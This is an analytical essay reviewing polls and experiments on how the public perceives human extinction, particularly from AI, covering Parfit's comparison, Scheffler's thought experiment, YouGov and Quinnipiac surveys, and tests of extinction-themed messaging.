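Counting victims also leaves out the children they would have had. Bodemer and colleagues used computer simulations to argue that people are right to dread sudden mass deaths more than the same number of deaths spread over time. They illustrate this with a population of 40, divided equally into four age groups, in which each young adult has one child. If an event kills five young adults at once, the population drops to 35 and then settles at 30 in the next generation. If a disease kills one young adult in each of five generations, the population reaches 30 much later. Added up over the generations, the number of people alive is 20 lower after the sudden event than with the disease.

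This harm is real, but it comes mainly from timing. The victims of the sudden event die earlier on average, so the population goes longer without the children they would have had. In the example of the 1,000 people, the deaths come at the same time under both arrangements, so this argument for dreading the common risk more does not apply.

Extinction differs from other mass deaths in that it leaves nobody to take the place of the dead. Nearly everyone now alive will be dead within about 120 years whatever happens, and people mostly accept this because others will have taken their place.

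### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. Measured in deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit expected most people to consider the first difference greater, but he thought the second was, because only extinction prevents all future generations from existing.

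Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction with 2,507 participants. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%.

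There were four variations on this basic version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people sterile but killed nobody. In the third, participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its population. In the last, they read that unless humanity went extinct, it would eventually enjoy a future without war, crime or depression.

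| Found extinction uniquely bad | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – |
| Excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate suffering and overlook what extinction would do to the future. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were animals or when people were sterilised rather than killed, although the effect of sterilisation fell just short of statistical significance in the US. The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries. Describing an excellent future raised the share further, but that description changed several things at once. It also said that humanity would recover if some people survived, and that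 extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

People may also have had reasons that the researchers don't discuss. In the basic version, a reader who imagines being caught up in the catastrophe goes from no risk of death to 80%, and then from 80% to 100%, so on purely selfish grounds the first step is four times as large. Someone who cares deeply about future generations might also think that most of the future is lost at the first step, because they doubt that civilisation could recover after losing 80% of people.

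The researchers also gave the test to 71 people who regarded reducing the risk of extinction or other permanent disasters for humanity as the most important cause. Of those who saw the basic version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad. Campaigners who share this view may therefore misjudge their audience. They see a large difference between "most people die" and "everyone dies", while most of the public hears a somewhat higher death toll. Public opinion on this point is not firm, however. In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert suggests that small changes in wording have such large effects because most people have hardly thought about the question.

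Conventional economists, like the public, tend to judge a disaster by the number of deaths. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life, so it gives no extra weight to deaths that come together. The US Environmental Protection Agency's value was about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. The judge Richard Posner tried to allow for the horror of extinction by using $28 million, 3.5 times as much. Assuming a future population of 12 billion, he put the value of preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion. His calculation gives each death more weight but still counts only the people who would die.

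### How high people rank extinction

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that how highly the public prioritizes preventing extinction also depends on how they are asked. In a 2022 survey of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues in 2024, preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

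The 2022 participants also said how likely extinction this century would have to be before it deserved top priority. The median answer was 30%, while their median estimate of the actual chance was 5%. In China, the medians were 40% and 15%. A 30% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths. That is a strangely high threshold for anyone who gives deaths that come together at least as much weight as separate deaths, though most respondents probably didn't do this calculation.

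In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered how likely human extinction had to be before people thought it justified top priority, from a median of 20% to 9.5%. Yet it had no detectable effect on how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and ordinary issues such as education. A 10- to 15-minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change priorities either, though it lowered people's median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed. But participants in the first experiment leaned slightly towards preventing extinction and those in the second leaned slightly towards the ordinary issues, which gives some reason for doubt.

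Respondents see extinction as more than a large number of deaths. When they rated possible reasons why it would be bad, the strongest included the loss of all human progress and the failure to protect future generations, along with the pain of the people dying.

### Doomsday after a long life

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses a thought experiment to separate the end of humanity from the reader's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. Someone who cared only about their own experiences would have no reason to mind. Scheffler thinks that nearly everyone would be appalled, and that many of their activities would seem pointless. A scientist looking for a cancer treatment that might take 50 years to develop would have little reason to continue, and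 a couple might decide not to have a child.

Some of the horror would be for friends and relatives who die in the collision. Scheffler therefore adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which all humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no more people will be born. He expects this prospect to cause widespread apathy and despair too. He concludes that, in some ways, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

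If he is right, a warning about "everyone" involves a loss that a warning about "you" does not, and a listener suffers that loss as soon as she believes the warning. Symbolic immortality is only part of the loss. The cancer scientist may not care whether anyone remembers her, but her work still depends on there being future patients.

Scheffler's prediction about how people would react may be wrong. In a reply published in the same book, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that many things, such as music and friendship, would keep their value. The sterilisation version of Parfit's comparison also gives a reason to doubt the prediction. Nobody dies in it, and humanity ends only if everyone becomes sterile, so if Scheffler is right, the step from 80% to 100% should seem overwhelmingly worse than the first step. Only 47% of the British participants and 29% of the Americans who answered thought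 it was worse. But they answered a brief question about an abstract scenario, which is very different from living in a world where the last schools are closing.

Even if Scheffler is right, the loss could lead to resignation as easily as to concern. Nobody in his story can stop the asteroid, so the scientist can only grieve or find other work. If she instead believed that AI might end humanity but people could prevent it, the patients she hopes to cure would give her a reason to support precautions.

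## What polls show, and the view that remoteness matters more than sharing

Scheffler's scientist knows that the asteroid is coming, but someone who reads that AI could kill everyone has to decide whether to believe it, and then whether it concerns them. According to the view that remoteness matters more than sharing, most people never get to the second question, because extinction from AI seems so distant and abstract that it would trouble them little even if it threatened them alone. Most of the evidence for this view comes from polls, whose results depend heavily on the question asked.

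### One question over three years

The polling company YouGov has asked one question often enough to show a trend. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov ran a second poll within days as part of a study of nine possible causes of extinction. Later figures come from YouGov (2023), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), and from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports a survey from late 2024 with nearly identical wording.

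| Date | People asked | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 45% |

Concern was almost the same in spring 2026 as in spring 2023, although AI had improved greatly and both the *Statement on AI Risk* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had appeared in between. Concern dipped between those dates by too much to be chance. The dip seems to conflict with Rethink Priorities' estimate that Americans worried slightly more about AI in early 2025 than in spring 2023, but Rethink Priorities had asked about worry in daily life, not about extinction. People may have grown more worried about AI in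 general while growing less concerned that it would end humanity.

Liberals and conservatives have also diverged, even though the total has stayed stable. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). The split seems to be recent. In an October 2025 study, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Less than a year later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

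Extinction would kill both liberals and conservatives at the same time, so neither sharing nor remoteness explains why only liberals became more concerned. Statements by political leaders may explain more of the difference, since President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction.

### Why another poll found much more concern

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about AI and human survival, 28 points more than in YouGov's spring survey. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned, compared with 18% in YouGov's.

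Some of the gap comes from undecided respondents. In YouGov's survey, 18% chose "not sure", while about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving these people out raises YouGov's figure to about 54% and Quinnipiac's to about 74%, which narrows the gap to 20 points.

Wording probably accounts for much of the remaining difference between the Quinnipiac and YouGov results. Quinnipiac asked about the chance that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, which is a much weaker claim than saying AI will end the human race. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, but expects most people to survive it, might report concern to Quinnipiac and none to YouGov.

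Both questions also leave "concerned" undefined. Some respondents may report how much they worry, given how likely they think extinction is, while others may report how terrible it would be and answer "very concerned" even if they consider it almost impossible. To the extent that people answer in the second way, these polls overstate personal concern.

Naming a cause also seems to raise concern. In YouGov's second 2023 survey, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race when asked early on, before the survey mentioned specific causes. Later, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons has a reason to be concerned about extinction. YouGov attributes the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it.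 This supports the view that remoteness matters, since a missile is much easier to picture than "the end of the human race".

Less drastic changes to the questionnaire made no difference. In the first 2023 survey, the question about extinction came after one about pausing AI research that mentioned "profound risks", and critics suspected this had frightened people. In the second, YouGov moved the pause question later, listed AI with eight other dangers, and first let respondents say that AI could not cause extinction. One in ten called it impossible, but the total was still 46%.

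### How likely people think extinction is

Poll results on likelihood differ even more. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026. Of these, 17% called it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, notes that a further 22% saw a very small risk or none. YouGov (2025) instead let 1,128 people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and few chose AI.

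| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is likely to end humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk | 63% |

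One person could give several of these answers without changing her mind. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction from AI at 15%, the median estimate in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey. She would probably tell The Argument that extinction was not likely, since 15% is well below half. She could tell Politico that the risk was moderate or even significant. If she thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were all more likely, she would leave AI out of her three choices. So the figures of 16%, 27% and 63% may reflect much the same public opinion.

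The difference between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, because both polls asked what was likely. The Argument surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, but that alone is unlikely to have halved the figure. Neither number is a reliable estimate of how many Americans expect AI to end humanity.

News reports can blur these distinctions further. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Worrying about something is different from judging it likely, and harm to people can fall far short of extinction.

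### The warnings of September 2026

The Politico, CBS and Quinnipiac polls followed an unusual burst of publicity. That month, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

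The publicity probably raised the figures, but it is unclear by how much. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry in Britain at the time of the warnings. In the United States, the warnings do not seem to have made people gloomier about their own lives. The Quinnipiac poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, hardly different from March. The warnings may have made people more afraid for human survival, but nobody can be sure without an earlier reading of the survival question.

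The warnings of 2023 had different effects in Britain and the United States. In 2016, 5% of people in Britain named AI as one of the three most likely causes of extinction, and YouGov (2023) reports a sudden 10-point rise around the time of the *Statement on AI Risk*. In the United States, 46% were concerned before the statement and 43% were six months after it. The American polls in April 2023 came after an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so concern may already have been unusually high. The British question also differed in measuring whether AI comes to mind ahead of other dangers.

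### Support for precaution

More Americans support precaution than report concern about extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop. In the same poll, 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% did the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

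Other polls have found results in the same direction. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In a YouGov poll in the spring, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less.

Support for a halt depends on what other options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was good enough and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac's respondents could also choose to slow down, and only 30% chose to stop. Many people who favour a pause over continuing would apparently be content with a slowdown.

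The exact wording of a question about a pause matters less. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% for the bare question, 61% when it mentioned the open letter and the fears expressed in it, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. With only about 330 people per version, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

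The difference between YouGov's two surveys was larger. The version that mentioned the letter got 69% support in the first survey but 61% in the second, where respondents had just considered nine ways humanity might end. If thinking about a danger to everyone made people more supportive of precaution, support should have risen. But this is only weak evidence against such an effect, because YouGov suggests that support fell as time passed after the letter, and the samples also differed slightly.

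Support for precaution can also come from fears other than extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

### Belief without priority

People can also support precaution and still give AI a low priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, while a quarter thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

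Many more people treat AI as a priority when they can rate each goal separately. About eight in ten adults in Labow's survey thought that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. People can rate every goal as important, but ranking one higher means ranking another lower, so the gap between 80% and 6% is partly due to the type of question.

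In a live conversation about The Argument's poll, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs attribute the low priority to the danger's remoteness. They argue that it stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then change fast. As an example, they cite voters' opposition to banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where exposure to AI is already greatest. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a leading issue. If that crisis were extinction, it would be too late, though a smaller disaster might come first.

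Two industries are not much evidence, and manufacturing workers had worried about robots for decades before modern AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports the argument better, because most of its respondents were surveyed twice within about four months. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government did too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Only the change on data centres was statistically significant.

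So the opinion that changed was about something people could expect to see for themselves. They may have been thinking of noise, water and electricity bills, which have little to do with extinction, but this is still the pattern the remoteness view predicts.

People who reject the *Statement on AI Risk* also often mention competing problems. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the reasons given by the 26% of the population who disagreed in the June 2023 survey. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, which would be about 9% of all adults. Climate change came up especially often.

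People who rank climate change above AI are still worried about a shared danger, because a hotter planet would affect nearly everyone too. This counts against the idea that AI ranks low because everyone shares the danger. But the reasons people give are not always the ones that influence them. If the thought that everyone would die together did reassure people, they might not notice, and they would be unlikely to mention it in a survey.

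### Danger to society and danger to oneself

A danger can seem remote because people have no experience of it, as well as because it is distant in time. In 1984, Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook proposed that news reports can change how serious people think a danger is for society without changing how much at risk they feel themselves. People judge their own risk largely from experience, such as a near miss on a motorway or a burglary at a neighbour's house. They have no comparable experience of extinction from AI, and cannot have any until it is too late. They can therefore fully accept a warning about humanity without feeling personally at risk.

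YouGov's survey of spring 2026 shows how far apart the two judgements can be:

| | For society | For oneself |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a lot of effect | 61% | 19% |
| The effects will be negative | 46% | 28% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI taking jobs | 76% | 36% (workers only) |

The Annenberg survey, which used a panel recruited by random sampling, found a similar gap. Of its respondents, 58% expected AI to have a negative impact on jobs, while about 41% of those who were working worried about their own job or hours.

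Few people had any personal experience to base their views on. In YouGov's survey, 2% said they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and 74% knew nobody who had. The share of people concerned about their own job has barely changed, from 35% in July 2023 to 36% in spring 2026.

People's judgements about the threat to humanity and the threat to themselves should agree for extinction, unlike for unemployment, but they don't seem to. In YouGov's survey, 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race, while 19% expected AI to affect their own life a lot. At least 26% of respondents were therefore concerned about the end of the human race but did not expect AI to affect them a lot.

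This is the best polling evidence for the remoteness view, although there is another possible explanation. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can be concerned about it and still correctly say that AI will most likely change her life only a little. Others may expect extinction to come after their death. In April 2023, 18% of Americans thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause, while 51% thought so about the next thousand years. So about a third of Americans thought extinction was at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, but not within ten.

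The gap for jobs matters here because unemployment, unlike extinction, would not happen to everyone. If people separate the danger to society from the danger to themselves even when the risk is not shared, then the comfort of sharing a fate is not needed to explain why they do the same with extinction.

But people do not always worry more about near and personal dangers. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 36% of workers were concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut, while 45% of the public were concerned about AI ending the human race. Losing a job is familiar, could happen next month and can affect one person alone, so both the remoteness view and the view that shared dangers feel smaller would lead us to expect more concern about jobs. Extinction is also far worse, however, which may outweigh these other factors. In August 2025, YouGov found more worry about AI's impact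 on people's future careers (35%) than on their current jobs (22%), so people can evidently worry about something some way off if they can picture themselves in it.

The link between using AI and worrying about it varies between polls. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. That fits the remoteness view, but age may explain the difference, since younger people were about twice as concerned as older people and may use AI more. In the Annenberg survey three years later, heavy users were the least pessimistic about AI's impact on the country (29% expected it to be negative, compared with 54% of non-users). Using AI may make an AI disaster easier to imagine while also making the technology seem more useful.

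### Other ways for humanity to end

Nuclear war and climate change also endanger people all over the world, so comparing them with AI helps test both views. YouGov's second survey in April 2023 asked about nine ways humanity could go extinct. Concern ranged from 66% for nuclear weapons and world war to 25% for an alien invasion. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) came slightly ahead of AI, and an asteroid (37%) came behind it. Sharing can't explain these differences, because everyone would share the same fate in all nine cases.

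For six of the nine, YouGov also reported how many people thought that extinction by that cause was at least somewhat likely:

| Cause of extinction | Likely | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

People's concern about each threat in this survey closely matched how likely they thought it was, except for an act of God, which many people may accept or feel unable to prevent. AI fits this pattern, with slightly more people concerned about it than thought it likely. If remoteness directly reduced concern about AI, fewer people should have been concerned than thought it likely. Remoteness may affect how AI ranks among political issues, but it did not visibly reduce concern in this survey, except perhaps by making the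 danger seem less likely.

An inability to have children is the only danger on the list that would not kill the respondents. Concern about it was 5 points below its judged likelihood, and the gap for nuclear weapons was about the same, so the prospect of dying does not seem to have added much concern. That prospect may have added fear that the comfort of dying together cancelled out, but a poll of this kind can't show whether this happened.

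A simple model shows why. Suppose that concern about danger *i* depends on how likely it seems (*L*<sub>i</sub>), how remote it seems (*R*<sub>i</sub>) and a fixed amount of comfort (*s*) that people take from sharing it:

*C*<sub>i</sub> = *a* + *bL*<sub>i</sub> − *cR*<sub>i</sub> − *s*

The difference in concern between two shared dangers, such as nuclear war (*n*) and AI (*m*), is then

*C*<sub>n</sub> − *C*<sub>m</sub> = *b*(*L*<sub>n</sub> − *L*<sub>m</sub>) − *c*(*R*<sub>n</sub> − *R*<sub>m</sub>)

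The comparison would look the same whether the comfort of sharing a danger were large, zero or even negative (if sharing made the danger more dreadful). Nuclear war shows that people can be very concerned about a shared danger, but they might still be more concerned about an equally likely danger to themselves alone.

Comparing age groups gives a rough test of whether remoteness in time matters. If a danger seems decades away, people over 65 have less personal reason to fear it. They were much less concerned than people under 30 about extinction from AI (30% against 60%) and from climate change, while age made no difference for nuclear weapons or world war, which could happen at any time. But a similar age gap appeared for asteroids, aliens and acts of God, which aren't expected at any particular time. Older people may also have lived through so many predictions of doom that they discount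 the less familiar ones.

Climate change is a less exact comparison, because most forecasts of it leave many survivors, but it shows that how remote a danger seems depends partly on the person. In the August 2025 survey, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans named it as one of the likeliest causes of extinction, though the physical danger was equally distant for both. For AI, the figures were 12% and 18%. Some Democrats may have left AI out because they chose climate change and could name no more than three causes, but the 6-point gap could also be chance.

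How remote a danger seems varies so much with what people already believe that remoteness can become an empty explanation, since researchers could easily call any danger that worries people near and any that doesn't remote. Supporters of the view count nuclear war as familiar because of Hiroshima and the Cold War, even though it has not happened since 1945 and few Americans have any experience of it. To test the view properly, researchers would have to measure how near a danger seems before they measure concern, or vary how near it seems themselves.

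A poll could do this by randomly giving people one of four descriptions of a fatal danger from AI, each with the same personal chance of death. The danger would arrive either in five years or in forty, and would either strike each person separately or kill everyone at once. If remoteness matters more, changing the date should change the answers more than changing who dies together. None of the polls on extinction from AI described here has varied either feature. (Trials that compare messages about extinction with messages about jobs or children come closer, because they at least change what people read.)

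## Whether extinction messages about AI change opinion

Polls record what people already think, while an experiment can show whether a message changes their views. Researchers and campaigners have tested many messages about AI, measuring appeal in some cases and persuasion in others. A message has appeal if people like it or find it more compelling than the alternatives. It persuades if people who receive it end up thinking or acting differently from similar people who don't. The more appealing message may not be the more persuasive one. For example, a man might much prefer a leaflet about jogging to one about bowel cancer, yet only the second might lead him to see a doctor.

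### A contest between messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to measure the appeal of 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and the least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

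Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, so they can't call every message excellent. The simplest score for message *i* is

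*s*<sub>i</sub> = (*b*<sub>i</sub> − *w*<sub>i</sub>) / *n*<sub>i</sub>

where *b*<sub>i</sub> is how often people chose it as the most compelling, *w*<sub>i</sub> is how often they chose it as the least compelling, and *n*<sub>i</sub> is how often they saw it. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so if all the messages appear equally often, the scores average zero however good or bad the messages are. More elaborate versions give each message a strength *u*<sub>i</sub> and set the chance that it wins a group of four at exp(*u*<sub>i</sub>) divided by the sum of exp(*u*<sub>j</sub>) over the four. Adding the same amount to all 18 strengths leaves every one of these chances unchanged.

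The method therefore can't distinguish 18 stirring messages from 18 dull ones. Suppose that 20% of people would sign a petition without reading any message, 40% after a message about jobs and 30% after one about extinction. The extinction message would come last even though it raised signing by half. It would also come last if it cut signing to 10%. A control group that read no message could have distinguished these cases, but the test didn't have one. Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond what they measured when they conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public.

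In the researchers' own focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most appealing theme might therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled that theme's average down from zero. A clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered the extinction average in the same way, though the low score was consistent across demographic groups, so it is unlikely to be only noise.

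Trippenbach and colleagues write as campaigners as well as researchers. They want a public movement that pressures politicians to regulate AI. They hope that rules such as independent audits and testing before release, though prompted by everyday harms, will also reduce the danger of catastrophe. They take extinction seriously, so they have no obvious motive to play it down. But before presenting the test, they argue that extinction messages fail, and they interpret the results in that light.

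Focus groups can also measure appeal from moment to moment with a dial test, in which participants turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of such tests that summer, in which the best-received order began with current problems and put catastrophe last. This suggests mentioning extinction late in a speech, and is not necessarily a reason to omit it. Listeners may be more willing to consider a strange claim after the speaker has said several things they agree with.

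Stories about a single person can be more compelling than large numbers. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that the most compelling of several stories about harm from AI had an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, even though this story was hypothetical and the others came from news reports. A story about one victim is nearly the opposite of a shared-fate message. However, a nerve agent is frightening in itself, so the weapon may explain the result as well as the victim does.

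### Five headlines about catastrophe

Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with three online experiments on 10,800 people in total. They ran the first and third in the United States and split the second between the United States and Britain.

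Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read nothing or to read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated which outcomes AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

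Compared with reading nothing, the catastrophic headlines changed the capability ratings as follows:

| Study and scale | Existential risks | Immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| Study 3, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.25 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Study 3, scale of 1 to 10 | +0.31 (not significant) | +0.14 (not significant) |

"Not significant" here means not significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69 in advance, and with so many tests a few will appear significant by chance.

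A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point. That is a modest effect, but five headlines is little exposure. On the longer scale, from 1 to 10, Hoes and Gilardi found a proportionally smaller shift, just over half the roughly 0.56 points that would match the 0.25 rise.

Headlines about catastrophe did not consistently reduce ratings of immediate harms. In the second study, they lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 on the longer scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third study, which had more participants, ratings rose slightly, but the rise could easily be due to chance. Evidently, people can worry about catastrophe without worrying less about present harms, at least over the few minutes such an experiment takes.

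Hoes and Gilardi write of public "concern", but these ratings are closest to judged likelihood. The first study asked about a petition and the second about AI policy, but the published argument is based on capability, likelihood and impact.

Participants rated existential risks below immediate harms for capability and likelihood, but about equal to them for impact. Taken literally, the impact ratings mean that a catastrophe for humanity would be no more significant than misinformation and bias, which people probably don't believe. Someone who rates job losses 8 on a scale that ends at 10 has little room to rate extinction higher. But if respondents don't use the top of the scale to separate extinction from much smaller harms, their ratings can't show how much the word "everyone" matters to them.

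A single sentence has had even less effect than five headlines. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some respondents in a nationally representative American survey a statement that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity." Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% who read no such sentence and 59% who read a positive one. Support for developing AI bears on support for precaution, but a three-point difference is small. The sentence also mentioned disrupted lives, so the difference may have little to do with extinction.

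### Fearful and hopeful articles

A whole article can have a larger effect. In an experiment at Oxford, 1,200 Americans read one of three articles on the dangers of advanced AI or, in the control group, no article. All three articles explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

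The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of its readers rated extinction risk from AI a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Each group had about 300 people, so this is a difference between roughly 27 people and 6. The share of readers who rated the risk a 1 was a third of the control group's share. However, readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset its effect.

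The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant, so they may have been equally effective. People who felt more fear still tended to support regulation more. The hopeful article frightened people less, but it seems to have compensated by making regulation look more effective.

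The fearful and hopeful articles also made people somewhat more likely to say that they would look for information about AI risk or start a conversation about it within six months. The researcher did not check whether they did. Each emotional tone had only one article, so the results might depend on something else about the writing. The researcher also warned that the study had tested too many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

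An experiment with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024 suggests that articles can change opinion about AI without mentioning extinction. A mock news story of about 400 words described how AI might harm jobs, health care, public safety and education. On a seven-point scale, people who read it rated AI's future impact on those areas and on quality of life 0.80 points lower than people who read only a definition of AI. The story's readers were also more inclined to think that AI's risks outweighed its benefits (0.67).

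Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21. Agreement that scientists should understand all of a new AI application's potential problems before releasing it rose by 0.31. Beliefs about AI changed much more than support for precaution did, perhaps because many people already supported regulation.

That experiment probably exaggerates its effects. The survey excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but the control group had no article to read. The remaining readers may have been more attentive or more interested in AI than the control group.

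In another online experiment, negative messages about AI's environmental impact also increased support for regulation. The Oxford result therefore can't show that messages about a threat to everyone are especially effective at increasing support. Testing that would require giving one group an article about extinction and another group an equally long and frightening article about a smaller danger.

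### Videos, arguments and an evening at Harvard

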